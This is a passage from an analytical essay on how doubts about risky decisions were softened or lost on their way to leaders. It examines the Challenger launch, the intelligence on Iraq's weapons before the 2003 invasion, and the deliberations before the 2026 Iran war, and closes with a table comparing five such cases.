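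The engineers didn't agree among themselves either. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of a failure of the main engines alone at 1 in 300, and the manufacturer's engineers estimated it at 1 in 10,000. An engineer who thought any flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster might still have been willing to launch, so we can't tell from these estimates who privately opposed launching Challenger in the cold.

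### Did the managers have any doubts to hide?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that years of flying with damaged O-rings had made the damage seem normal, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. *Times Higher Education* quotes her as writing that the "dominant belief" among the managers and engineers closest to the boosters was that the joints were an acceptable risk. In her view they weren't breaking the rules, and *Astronomy* notes that NASA followed every prescribed procedure. If she is right, many of the managers were overconfident and had no private doubts to pass on.

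The O-rings' history gives her a lot of support. The designers never expected hot gas to touch the rings. After it damaged one in 1981, engineers looked for causes, adjusted the putty and the leak tests, and kept flying. By 1984 NASA was accepting up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent flights until the problem was solved, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

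Some managers were reassured that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

Normalisation also helps explain why so little had reached the top before the night before the launch. In February 1985 Thiokol and Marshall warned, in an 18-page analysis of the damage from the 53-degree launch, that cold made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, it was a single page that didn't mention temperature. The backup ring was one reason given there for accepting the risk, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring in 1982. People who thought the problem was under control could have cut the warning without meaning to deceive anyone.

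But Vaughan's explanation doesn't fit everyone. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight unless Thiokol set up a team to fix the joints. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to believe the company should stop shipping motors. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told other members of the team working on the seals.

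Lund's view is less clear. He recommended against the launch at about ten o'clock and supported it an hour later. He testified that he couldn't prove the motor would fail, but not that he had become convinced it would work, so he may well have still had doubts. Mulloy's behaviour fits Vaughan's account better, since he told Lucas about Thiokol's concern when he could have kept it quiet, and he still maintained after the accident that it had been a matter for his own level. If Aldrich had phoned Mulloy at midnight and asked for his honest opinion, Mulloy would probably have said that the boosters were ready, and Aldrich would have had to ask Boisjoly to hear the doubts.

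## Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003: caveats removed on the way up

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and got rid of his biological weapons soon after. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, often called the Silberman-Robb commission, to find out what had gone wrong. The commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

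Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' doubts reached only middle managers. Some of the doubts about Iraq's weapons went higher, because government experts wrote them into a document meant for the president and Congress. Those doubts became harder to find each time officials summarised the document, and doubts about one crucial informant were never included in it.

### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for this purpose. Analysts at the Energy Department, home of the government's main nuclear experts, disagreed. They wrote in August 2001 that the tubes "could be used" for centrifuges but were "not well-suited" to them, and that they had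 the same dimensions as the tubes in a rocket that Iraq already made.

The CIA told senior officials about the disagreement, but added that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. The added claim was true, but it made the doubters' concession look like support for the CIA's case.

On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, within three weeks. An Estimate normally takes several months. The agencies settled most of their differences in one long meeting and finished the Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CIA, 2002), in early October. It was secret, and it opened with a few pages of "key judgements" for busy readers. The same month the CIA published a shorter version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), usually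 called the white paper. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council.

The table follows two claims through these stages. The second is that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories.

| Stage | Aluminium tubes | Mobile laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Early agency reports | "not well-suited" to centrifuges (Energy Department, 2001) | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has made biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it (2000) |
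| Estimate's key judgements | "Most agencies believe" they help provide "compelling evidence" of a nuclear effort; the Energy Department thinks they "probably are not part of the program" | "Baghdad has mobile facilities" |
| White paper | "Most intelligence specialists" think they are for centrifuges, "but some believe" they are for conventional weapons | Iraq's capability "includes mobile facilities" |
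| Powell's speech | "Most U.S. experts" say centrifuges; "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" say rockets | "We know that Iraq has at least seven" |

The claim about the laboratories had lost its caveats by the time it reached the key judgements. The white paper and Powell's speech to the UN both mentioned the disagreement about the tubes, but neither identified the dissenters. Readers of the white paper couldn't tell that "some" included the government's own nuclear experts, and Powell didn't mention that the "other experts" included his own department's intelligence bureau, INR.

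In the secret Estimate, the Energy Department's dissent was one bracketed sentence inside a bullet point about the tubes. A note in the first paragraph referred readers to INR's longer "alternative view", two paragraphs at the end of the key judgements. There INR wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was pursuing a full nuclear programme, and that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. On page 84, in an annex, INR called another claim, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, "highly dubious". Bush repeated that claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. Inspectors later found that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries.

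Counting agencies also hid a disagreement about the evidence. Without the aluminium tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wouldn't have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other purchases and the reports about African uranium. The key judgements combined these positions as the view of "most agencies". But anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view that the other evidence was too weak would have concluded that the case failed, which was roughly the position of the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR).

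Some of the doubts about the nuclear programme did reach Bush. The one-page summary written for him included INR's judgment that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". He received this, the main doubt, as the opinion of a single agency that the others had outvoted.

### What the white paper left out

The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words in the Estimate's key judgements that the public version, a white paper, lacked. These include INR's dissent and the admission that "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The body of the white paper has a version of this sentence, but it attributes the missing information to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts", which a reader would take as a further sign of guilt.

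Smaller changes had a similar effect. "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes became "Iraq has continued" them. The Estimate included the caveat that there was "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before guessing its size, and the white paper's key judgements gave a guess without the caveat. "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents became a flat statement that production had begun, "probably including" those four, so the doubt now applied only to which agents Iraq was making.

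Clumsy paperwork partly explains the missing caveats. In May 2002, the White House asked for a public paper, months before anybody asked for the Estimate. Officials kept working on both at once when they should have derived one from the other. According to the WMD Commission, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared when officials tried to make the two documents match. People retelling forecasts in Graeber and colleagues' experiment also dropped caveats, but they were speaking from memory, whereas the officials had the caveats in front of them. In July 2004, the Senate intelligence committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

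The public couldn't compare the two versions until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the White House released parts of the Estimate. King (2003), a Republican congressman, put them in the Congressional Record to show that the agencies had a "consensus view" that Saddam was trying to rebuild his nuclear capacity, although the released material included INR's dissent.

### The informant called Curveball

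The claim about mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, but refused to let American officers question him. The DIA sent almost 100 of his reports to other agencies without checking whether he was honest, because the officials responsible saw themselves as a mere "conduit".

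The Estimate credited the claim to several sources. Besides Curveball there were three, each of whom had supplied one report. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report. Suppose each source has a one in three chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 81. A reader who knew that nearly everything came from one man would have put the chance that the claim was wrong much closer to one in three.

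The Estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that the laboratories he described were technically possible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he could be trusted.

Some people at the CIA had reasons not to trust Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

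The head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans said he had lunch with a German intelligence officer in the autumn of 2002 and asked to see Curveball. The officer told him that Curveball was "crazy" and perhaps a fabricator, and that the Germans would deny saying so. The division head passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there were plenty of other sources. He learned otherwise only shortly before Powell's speech.

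On 19 December one of his subordinates argued in a heated meeting that the CIA shouldn't rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that it should. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had organised the meeting and wrote a summary the next day. The assistant began with the reasons for believing Curveball, and wrote that the agencies had judged him credible "after an exhaustive review". Further down, in a question-and-answer section, the assistant noted that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their opinion of him.

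The subordinate's e-mail before the meeting was milder than what she argued there. "Although no one asked," she wrote, Curveball had probably had some access to what he described and was possibly "embellishing, a bit". She may have softened her doubts when she wrote them down, or she and her boss may later have remembered their warnings as stronger than they were, as people tend to once they know the outcome. The first explanation seems more likely, because the assistant also remembered her arguing that the reporting did not "hold up", and he had nothing to gain by saying so. The WMD Commission likewise found that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed" in writing and as it rose through the agency.

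It is harder to establish whether McLaughlin and George Tenet, the CIA's director, were warned. The division head said he warned McLaughlin in person before the speech and told Tenet by phone the night before it that the German reporting had problems. He remembered Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball, and McLaughlin didn't remember any warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* notes that Tenet and McLaughlin had both left the CIA by the time these accounts came out. All three men still had reputations to protect, so the best evidence is the e-mails, which prove that serious doubts reached McLaughlin's office but not that anyone told McLaughlin or Tenet how serious they were.

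The Senate committee published a blunter e-mail exchange from the day before the speech. The American who had met Curveball read a draft and sent his concerns to a CIA official. The official replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in charge probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. But he added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. This is a rare written record of an official explaining why a doubt seemed hardly worth passing on.

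Powell spent days trying to remove weak evidence from the speech, so he probably would have listened to doubts. He told the Security Council that an eyewitness had described the laboratories, and that solid sources supported every statement he made. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that both official American investigations traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he hadn't been in Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed an accident there.

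This could happen without anyone deciding to deceive Powell. Several people who knew about the problems with Curveball's reliability didn't know how much depended on him. Others knew he was the main source but said they had never heard about the problems. Some analysts at the CIA's weapons centre knew both things but still believed him.

### "Slam dunk"

Bush and his senior officials could also have asked how much evidence there was, as Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, did. Major General Glen Shaffer, the Joint Staff's intelligence chief, answered him in a paper dated 5 September 2002. Shaffer put the staff's knowledge of different parts of Iraq's programmes at anywhere from zero to about 75 per cent, and wrote that perhaps 90 per cent of their knowledge of the nuclear programme was based on analysis of imprecise intelligence. These figures were rough impressions of the staff's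 knowledge, not probabilities that Iraq had weapons.

Rumsfeld forwarded the paper to General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 9 September, the same day Durbin asked for the Estimate. The journalist John Walcott reported in *Politico* in 2016 that Rumsfeld didn't share it with Powell or the CIA's leaders. There is no good evidence that Bush saw it. A month later the Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

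Bush had a chance to hear about the weaknesses on 21 December 2002, when McLaughlin presented the evidence to him in the Oval Office. In *Plan of Attack* (2004), the journalist Bob Woodward writes that Bush was unimpressed and asked Tenet whether this was the best they had. Tenet told him the case was a "slam dunk", a basketball term for a shot that can't miss, and repeated it when Bush asked how confident he was.

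Tenet gave a different account in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). He agreed that he had used the words, but said the meeting was about what to tell the public. He said he meant that they could easily strengthen the public case by declassifying more intelligence. In his view, Bush had effectively decided on war by then, and officials later leaked the remark to make Tenet a scapegoat.

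In both versions the president found the evidence weak and his chief intelligence adviser reassured him. If Woodward is right, Bush asked the question a leader should ask, and Tenet told him how confident he was instead of discussing the sources. If Tenet is right, we can learn less from the remark about Bush's decision, but Tenet still missed an opportunity to explain why the presentation was thin. The argument about Curveball had taken place two days earlier, at a meeting called by McLaughlin's assistant.

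Neither version suggests that Tenet was hiding a doubt. He seems to have believed that Iraq had the weapons, so he would have given the same answer if asked for his private assessment.

### Did politicians put pressure on the analysts?

The official inquiries found no proof that politicians made analysts change their conclusions. The Senate committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce them, although three Democratic members added that the pressure had been unusual. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and they all said that political pressure had never changed their judgements. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that Prime Minister Tony Blair's office had not improperly influenced the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons. But it found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.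 Blair had written in the foreword that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and the inquiry said that his intelligence advisers should have told him that the intelligence did not establish this.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, argued that the American commission had buried evidence against its own conclusion. Near the end of its chapter on Iraq, the commission described two CIA analysts, one of whom had questioned Curveball, who lost their positions after challenging the agency's judgements. But both raised their objections in late 2003, after the invasion, so their treatment can't have influenced the Estimate. It is better evidence of how CIA managers treated people who said the agency had been wrong.

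Paul Pillar, who oversaw the agencies' analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries would have found only the crudest kind of pressure, because they had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. Analysts knew that the administration was heading for war and which conclusions it would welcome. They could lean towards those conclusions without noticing, and then truthfully deny that anyone had pressured them.

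The commission's evidence gives Pillar some support. Working-level analysts described managers who rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure, but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. He didn't say that the department privately believed otherwise, but its reluctance plainly wasn't based only on the evidence. Pillar seems to have been milder in what he told the commission than in his article. The commission's report doesn't name him, but it cites the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, which was Pillar's post at the time. That official described a "climate" of concern with Iraq's weapons, but said that it hadn't dictated the analysts' view and that he didn't see how they could have reached a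 different conclusion from the intelligence they had.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who examined the inquiries in 2006 and returned to the subject in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), doubted that pressure explained the main error. He pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq had such weapons, and that the CIA resisted the administration's claims of a close link between Saddam and al-Qaeda despite pressure that was at least as strong. He accepted that the political climate probably made analysts more certain than they should have been and less willing to reconsider.

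British analysts shared the Americans' suspicion of Iraq but claimed to know less. They agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges, but noted that there was no definitive intelligence that the tubes were meant for a nuclear programme.

### Sincere error, and what the missing doubts explain

Most analysts believed what they wrote. After the Gulf War in 1991 they had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they didn't want Saddam to fool them again. So they wanted proof that he had no weapons, as NASA's managers had wanted proof that the seals would fail. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a "cover story". In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, and the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for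 centrifuges. The Estimate's drafters thought it suspicious that Iraq would pay as much as $17.50 for each tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise one.

Jervis argued that the analysts relied more on plausibility than they realised. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had lied to inspectors and was putting up with ruinous sanctions, so it seemed plausible to them that he was hiding something. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their overall conclusion.

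The missing doubts explain more about the claim that Iraq had biological weapons than about the claims for its other weapons. Before Curveball, the agencies had said that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, and largely because of his reports they began to say that it did. McLaughlin's assistant acknowledged that without Curveball they had one other human source and "not much more". An honest description of Curveball would have returned the claim to something like the earlier "could".

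On nuclear weapons, the main dissenters put their doubts in writing, but the other agencies outvoted them. Even INR thought Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire nuclear-related capabilities, which was more than the investigators found.

Few people seem to have doubted that Iraq had chemical weapons. Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center later complained that the Estimate had left out their lower figure for the stockpile, 10 to 100 tons instead of 100 to 500. The WMD Commission rejected the accusation that anyone had deliberately suppressed their view, because their center had several chances to record a dissent and never did. The correct figure was close to zero. Even if every doubt had reached Bush in full, nearly all his advisers would still have told him that Saddam had chemical weapons. Pillar thinks hearing the doubts wouldn't have mattered,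 because the administration was using intelligence to justify a war it had already chosen. Congress and the public hadn't already chosen war, and they had only the white paper and speeches like Powell's to go on.

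## The Iran war, 2026: risks listed without a recommendation

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. President Donald Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep the country from building a nuclear weapon and give Iranians a chance to remove their government. Several of his advisers reportedly had doubts beforehand. Vice President JD Vance told Trump about his, but Trump's top general reportedly listed the risks without saying what he thought of the plan.

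Unlike the Iraq case, this one has no declassified files or official inquiries yet. The public record consists of the attack itself, Trump's posts and speeches, and statements by spokesmen. Nearly everything else comes from anonymous officials. Some talked to reporters before the attack, when nobody knew how the war would go, and others months later, when they had reason to distance themselves from it.

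### From Netanyahu's presentation to the attack

The fullest account of the deliberations, *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* in The Irish Times, comes from New York Times reporting for a forthcoming book. It relies on anonymous interviews, and the White House declined to comment.

According to this account, Binyamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, made his case to Trump in the White House Situation Room on 11 February. He and his officials said bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme within weeks. They thought this would leave Iran's government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. They also thought Iran was unlikely to do much harm to American interests nearby, and expected street protests to resume and perhaps bring the government down. Netanyahu spoke in a "confident monotone", and Trump answered,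 "Sounds good to me."

American intelligence analysts worked overnight to check these claims. They divided the plan into four parts: killing Khamenei, crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, a popular uprising, and a new secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the other two detached from reality. On 12 February John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, briefed Trump on the assessment and called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, added, "In other words, it's bullshit."

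Trump then asked General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for his view. Caine said the Israelis routinely "oversell", according to Mediaite's *Explosive NY Times Report Reveals Vance Warned Iran War Would Be a ‘Disaster’*, which quotes the same reporting. Trump concluded that regime change would be "their problem".

The doubts about Iraq's weapons had weakened on their way to the president, but Ratcliffe's summary was at least as blunt as the analysts' assessment. Once Trump decided he could attack without an uprising or a new government, however, the warning no longer counted against the attack. He still needed to cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, and the analysts had called that achievable. Like "could work", "achievable" leaves out how likely success is and what losses it would involve. Iran went on to strike neighbouring countries and close the strait.

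The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, also concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the current leaders died. AP's *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn’t likely to change leadership* (2026) attributes this finding to two anonymous people who described the classified report. NDTV's *US Intel Warned Iran Regime Change 'Unlikely' Even After War* adds that the council finished the report a week before the attack and didn't consider sending in American troops or arming the Kurds.

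Richard Goldberg, who worked for Trump in his first term, told AP that an intelligence assessment is "almost like an op-ed". Intelligence agencies had badly misjudged how long the governments of Afghanistan and Ukraine would survive. They have been right about Iran so far, since its clerics replaced Khamenei with his son, who is reportedly even more hardline.

On 26 February, Trump held his last Situation Room meeting before the attack. Reuters reported discussions there that day in an article carried by Ynet, *Officials warned Trump that Iran strike is 'high risk, high reward'*. The behavioural scientist Pantelis Solomou describes who said what in a Cyprus Mail column, but he doesn't name a source, so his account is second-hand. He writes that Trump went round the table, as Kennedy had on 4 April 1961, and that everyone's position was already known.

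The table combines his account with the Times reporting. Every entry depends on unnamed sources, and Caine's spokesman disputes that Caine held anything back.

| Adviser | Reported private view | Reported answer on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| Caine | The war was a terrible idea | Listed risks (munitions, securing the strait, what would come next) and gave no opinion |
| Vance | Opposed the war, and had told Trump so | Called it "a bad idea" but promised to support it |
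| Rubio | Ambivalent; preferred economic and diplomatic pressure to a full-scale war | Gave a narrow technical answer |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Worried about another war in the Middle East | Didn't weigh in, because she didn't see military decisions as her role |

Vance was clearer than the others, but his earlier advice may have weakened his objection. He had first opposed any strikes and then argued for limited ones. When Trump seemed set on a large campaign, Vance urged him to attack quickly and with overwhelming force. *Vance, Rubio and others in Trump's inner circle preached caution on Iran* (Cancryn, 2026) also reports this last change, citing two anonymous people. Someone who joined the discussion late could have taken Vance for a supporter of the war.

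### What a list of risks leaves out

The list Caine gave Trump, as Solomou reports it, covered what might go wrong but not how likely the plan was to work. Suppose a general thinks an attack can succeed only if the missile stockpile lasts, ships can keep using the strait, and Iran ends up with a government willing to make a deal. He puts the chances at 80, 70 and 60 per cent. Each condition will probably be met, so a president who considers them one at a time may feel reassured. But if they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. So the general expects the plan to fail, but he could describe every risk accurately without the president realising that.

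A general who thought the plan would probably succeed would also have mentioned munitions and the strait, so the president learns little from the list about whether this general doubts the plan. He needs either a forecast of how likely the plan is to achieve its aims and with what losses, or a recommendation about whether to go ahead. A general could give an attack a 34 per cent chance of success and still recommend it if he thought waiting was worse. Netanyahu reportedly argued this way, acknowledging the risks when the Americans asked about them but saying that the risks of doing nothing were greater.

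A few days before the attack, *Balancing act*, by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky for CNN, reported that Caine had been unable to tell a Situation Room meeting what a regime-change operation in Iran would lead to. He had seemed more confident a few months earlier about the operation that captured Venezuela's leader in January. Trump might have taken that change as a warning, if he noticed it.

But Trump also reportedly heard reassurance. According to an August Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint, officials who attended the meetings said that Trump dismissed concerns by suggesting that the military could handle problems as they arose. Caine and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, replied more than once that they would navigate any complications. They may have meant only that the armed forces would follow orders and do their best, but Trump could easily have understood them to mean that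 the problems were solvable.

Something like this may have happened with the munitions shortage. The Washington Post's *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (2026) cites two anonymous people who said that Trump demanded to know at a meeting in late July why he had apparently been misled about it. *Trump 'clashes with Hegseth' over missile shortages* (Smith, 2026) reports that Trump said he thought the issue "had been fixed". The White House denied that the confrontation happened. If it did, and if Caine listed munitions among the risks in February, then Trump had heard about the problem and later believed that someone had solved it. He may also have been looking for someone to blame.

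### Was it Caine's job to say what he thought?

By 23 February, before the attack, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and Axios had reported that Caine was warning of casualties, munitions shortages, a lack of allied support and a prolonged conflict. Trump replied in a post that it was "100 per cent incorrect" that Caine was against going to war, and that Caine thought it would be "something easily won". But Khaleej Times' *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (2026) describes the reports as saying that Caine had warned of risks, which he could have done without opposing the war. Trump was also about to hold another round of talks with Iran, so he had reason to sound sure of victory whatever Caine had told him.

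Bertrand and colleagues, who interviewed ten current and former officials, reported that Caine spoke openly at the Pentagon about the downsides but was more reserved around Trump. One source said, "He's definitely pulling punches." Caine reportedly wanted to avoid the kind of clashes that General Mark Milley, an earlier chairman, had with Trump. He also reportedly wanted to keep his own influence, which is the motive behind Thomson's effectiveness trap.

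Joe Holstead, the Joint Staff's spokesman, denied this on the record. He said the chairman's legal role is to give military advice to the president, the Defense Secretary and the National Security Council, and that Caine does this by confidentially giving them a full range of options, with the effects and risks of each. According to Holstead, Caine "does not advocate for a single course of action" or bring his personal preferences into the discussion. Caine's supporters add that a general should not dictate policy.

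They have a good argument. Voters elected the president to answer political questions, such as whether destroying Iran's missiles is worth the lives of American troops. If the chairman campaigned inside the government for or against wars, he would be using his rank to influence decisions that belong to elected officials.

Critics think Caine owes the president more than options. O'Neill (2026), in *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, argues that the chairman's job is to give his best military judgement about whether a policy is feasible and what it will cost, and that his access loses its purpose if he softens that judgement to keep it. O'Neill, a regular critic of the administration, does not go as far as saying that Caine failed in his duties. He also attributes the "pulling punches" remark to an August report, but CNN had published it before the attack, which makes it better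 evidence because it rules out hindsight.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Whether the navy could keep the strait open is a military question, so Caine could have given Trump a forecast without telling him whether to attack. Holstead's description of the role allows for that, but it doesn't explain why Caine would have been franker at the Pentagon than with Trump, if he was. One innocent explanation is that officers plan operations by looking for problems, so he would have talked about them more there.

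Trump's own claim is harder to reconcile with the official position. He had told the public what Caine's opinion was, and that same week Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, told CNN that any suggestion that Caine was giving his personal or political opinion was "completely false".

### A failure of advice, or a decision against advice?

If the anonymous officials are right, Trump heard plenty of plain warnings. According to the Wall Street Journal, a few days before the attack he asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether a full-scale assault was a good idea. She told him that killing Khamenei would probably bring in a more hardline government open to acquiring nuclear weapons. She also said that Iran would rush to close the strait and strike American forces and their partners. Military leaders warned him about casualties and the weapons stockpile. Vance argued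 that negotiations might work, and that if they failed, Trump would have more legitimacy to attack.

These officials described the warnings after many had come true, so they may remember the warnings as sharper than they were. But around the time of the attack, a US official told Reuters that briefers had been blunt about the risk of significant American casualties. The official said they had also called the operation high-risk and high-reward and described a possible "generational shift" in the region in America's favour. Trump said in his video announcing the attack that "the lives of courageous American heroes may be lost", so he clearly knew about the risk of casualties.

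On regime change, Trump seems to have gone against advice, or at least decided that he could do without the part his advisers thought impossible. The doubts he didn't hear better explain his confidence that the military could cope with everything else. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Pentagon presentations of "decisive" options eventually swayed him. If so, he gave most weight to the people who told him they could handle complications. A clear forecast from Caine might have counted for more than another objection from Vance, whose dislike of foreign wars was well known.

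A recommendation might also have made no difference. People at the 11 February meeting already thought that Trump had nearly made up his mind. Cancryn reports that Vance and other senior officials put up little resistance once they saw war as inevitable. But if Trump was less certain than they thought, they helped to bring the war about by not resisting more.

Trump had also reduced the number of people whose job was to question the plan. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found he had cut the National Security Council's staff from about 200 to fewer than 100. One former official described a "fear of bringing bad news to the president". Two others defended a smaller council, saying it can act faster in a crisis. Former officials also said that a larger staff could have looked harder at whether Iran would close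 the strait. Gabbard reportedly told Trump that Iran would close it, so a larger staff might have been more useful for planning a response.

### After the attack

Caine and Vance objected again on 24 July, raising concerns about escalation at a White House meeting as the United States appeared to pause its bombing, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Trump later postponed a much larger attack. A senior official said Trump held off because allies in the region feared retaliation against their energy industries, so the advisers' doubts may not have changed his decision.

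In August CNN reported that Caine was privately urging other senior officials to find a way out of the war. He reportedly warned Trump about the risks but also emphasised to him that American forces could do significant damage (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Trump's top general seeks path out of Iran war*). Holstead refused to discuss confidential conversations and dismissed the sources as "agenda-driven" people who hadn't been there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump's top general reportedly believes the Iran war has reached a dead end*.

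By November Trump had been asking allies how well Hegseth and Caine, who had sounded optimistic, were doing their jobs, according to two outside advisers cited by The Atlantic. One of them said that Hegseth "is good at telling the president what he wants to hear". Hilotin's *Trump questions Hegseth, Caine after 'rosy' Iran war forecasts* reports that the White House replied that Trump had "full confidence" in both men. RadarOnline's *'Dead Wrong'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon called the suggestion that Hegseth withheld anything "dead wrong".

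Trump was also asking about Caine, even though Caine had reportedly warned him about many of the problems. But The Atlantic counted Caine among the most publicly optimistic advisers early in the war, so Trump may have remembered the reassurances better than the risks. If Trump does punish these advisers, Van Zant's results suggest that future advisers may be no more candid.

The war had cost $48.3 billion by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Tells Troops Iran War Will End*, and the two sides were exchanging fire again after a two-month lull. On 26 November, with still no settlement, Trump said victory would come "whenever I want it to be", according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

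Trump could still get a deal that limits Iran's nuclear programme, and some of the people now telling reporters about their doubts might then prefer to be remembered as supporters. Nobody outside the government can yet establish what Caine expected to happen or what he told Trump when they were alone. Notes from the time could settle this, but historians waited decades to see some of the most revealing notes on the Bay of Pigs.

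## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the five cases, people who knew a lot about the plan doubted it, and at least one of them said so before the decision. The table compares what happened to those doubts. Its last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the decisions.

| Case | Main doubters | Evidence of their doubts | Where the doubts stopped | What the doubters risked | Could candour have changed the decision? |
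|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs | Gray, Schlesinger, Dulles (who expected to need American forces) | Strong for Schlesinger (memos from the time); weaker for Gray and Dulles (later recollections) | The Chiefs' vague review; private memos; Dulles's deliberate silence | A name as a nuisance; for Dulles, losing a plan he wanted | Possibly, if Dulles had spoken |
| Vietnam | McNamara, Ball, Humphrey | Strong: memos and diaries | McNamara told his friends most, Johnson less and his colleagues least | Access to Johnson | Doubtful, as Johnson had heard most of the bad news |
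| Challenger | Boisjoly, Thompson, McDonald | Strong: a 1985 letter, and testimony that mostly agreed | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | A major customer's anger | Very likely |
| Iraq | The Energy Department (about the tubes), INR, some CIA officers | Strong for the written dissents; mixed for Curveball | Summaries, and discussions inside the CIA | Their standing with managers who favoured the consensus | Unlikely for Bush; more likely for Powell's speech |
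| Iran | Vance, Caine | Weak: mostly anonymous officials | Caine's list of risks; Vance's doubts reached Trump | Influence with Trump | Unclear |

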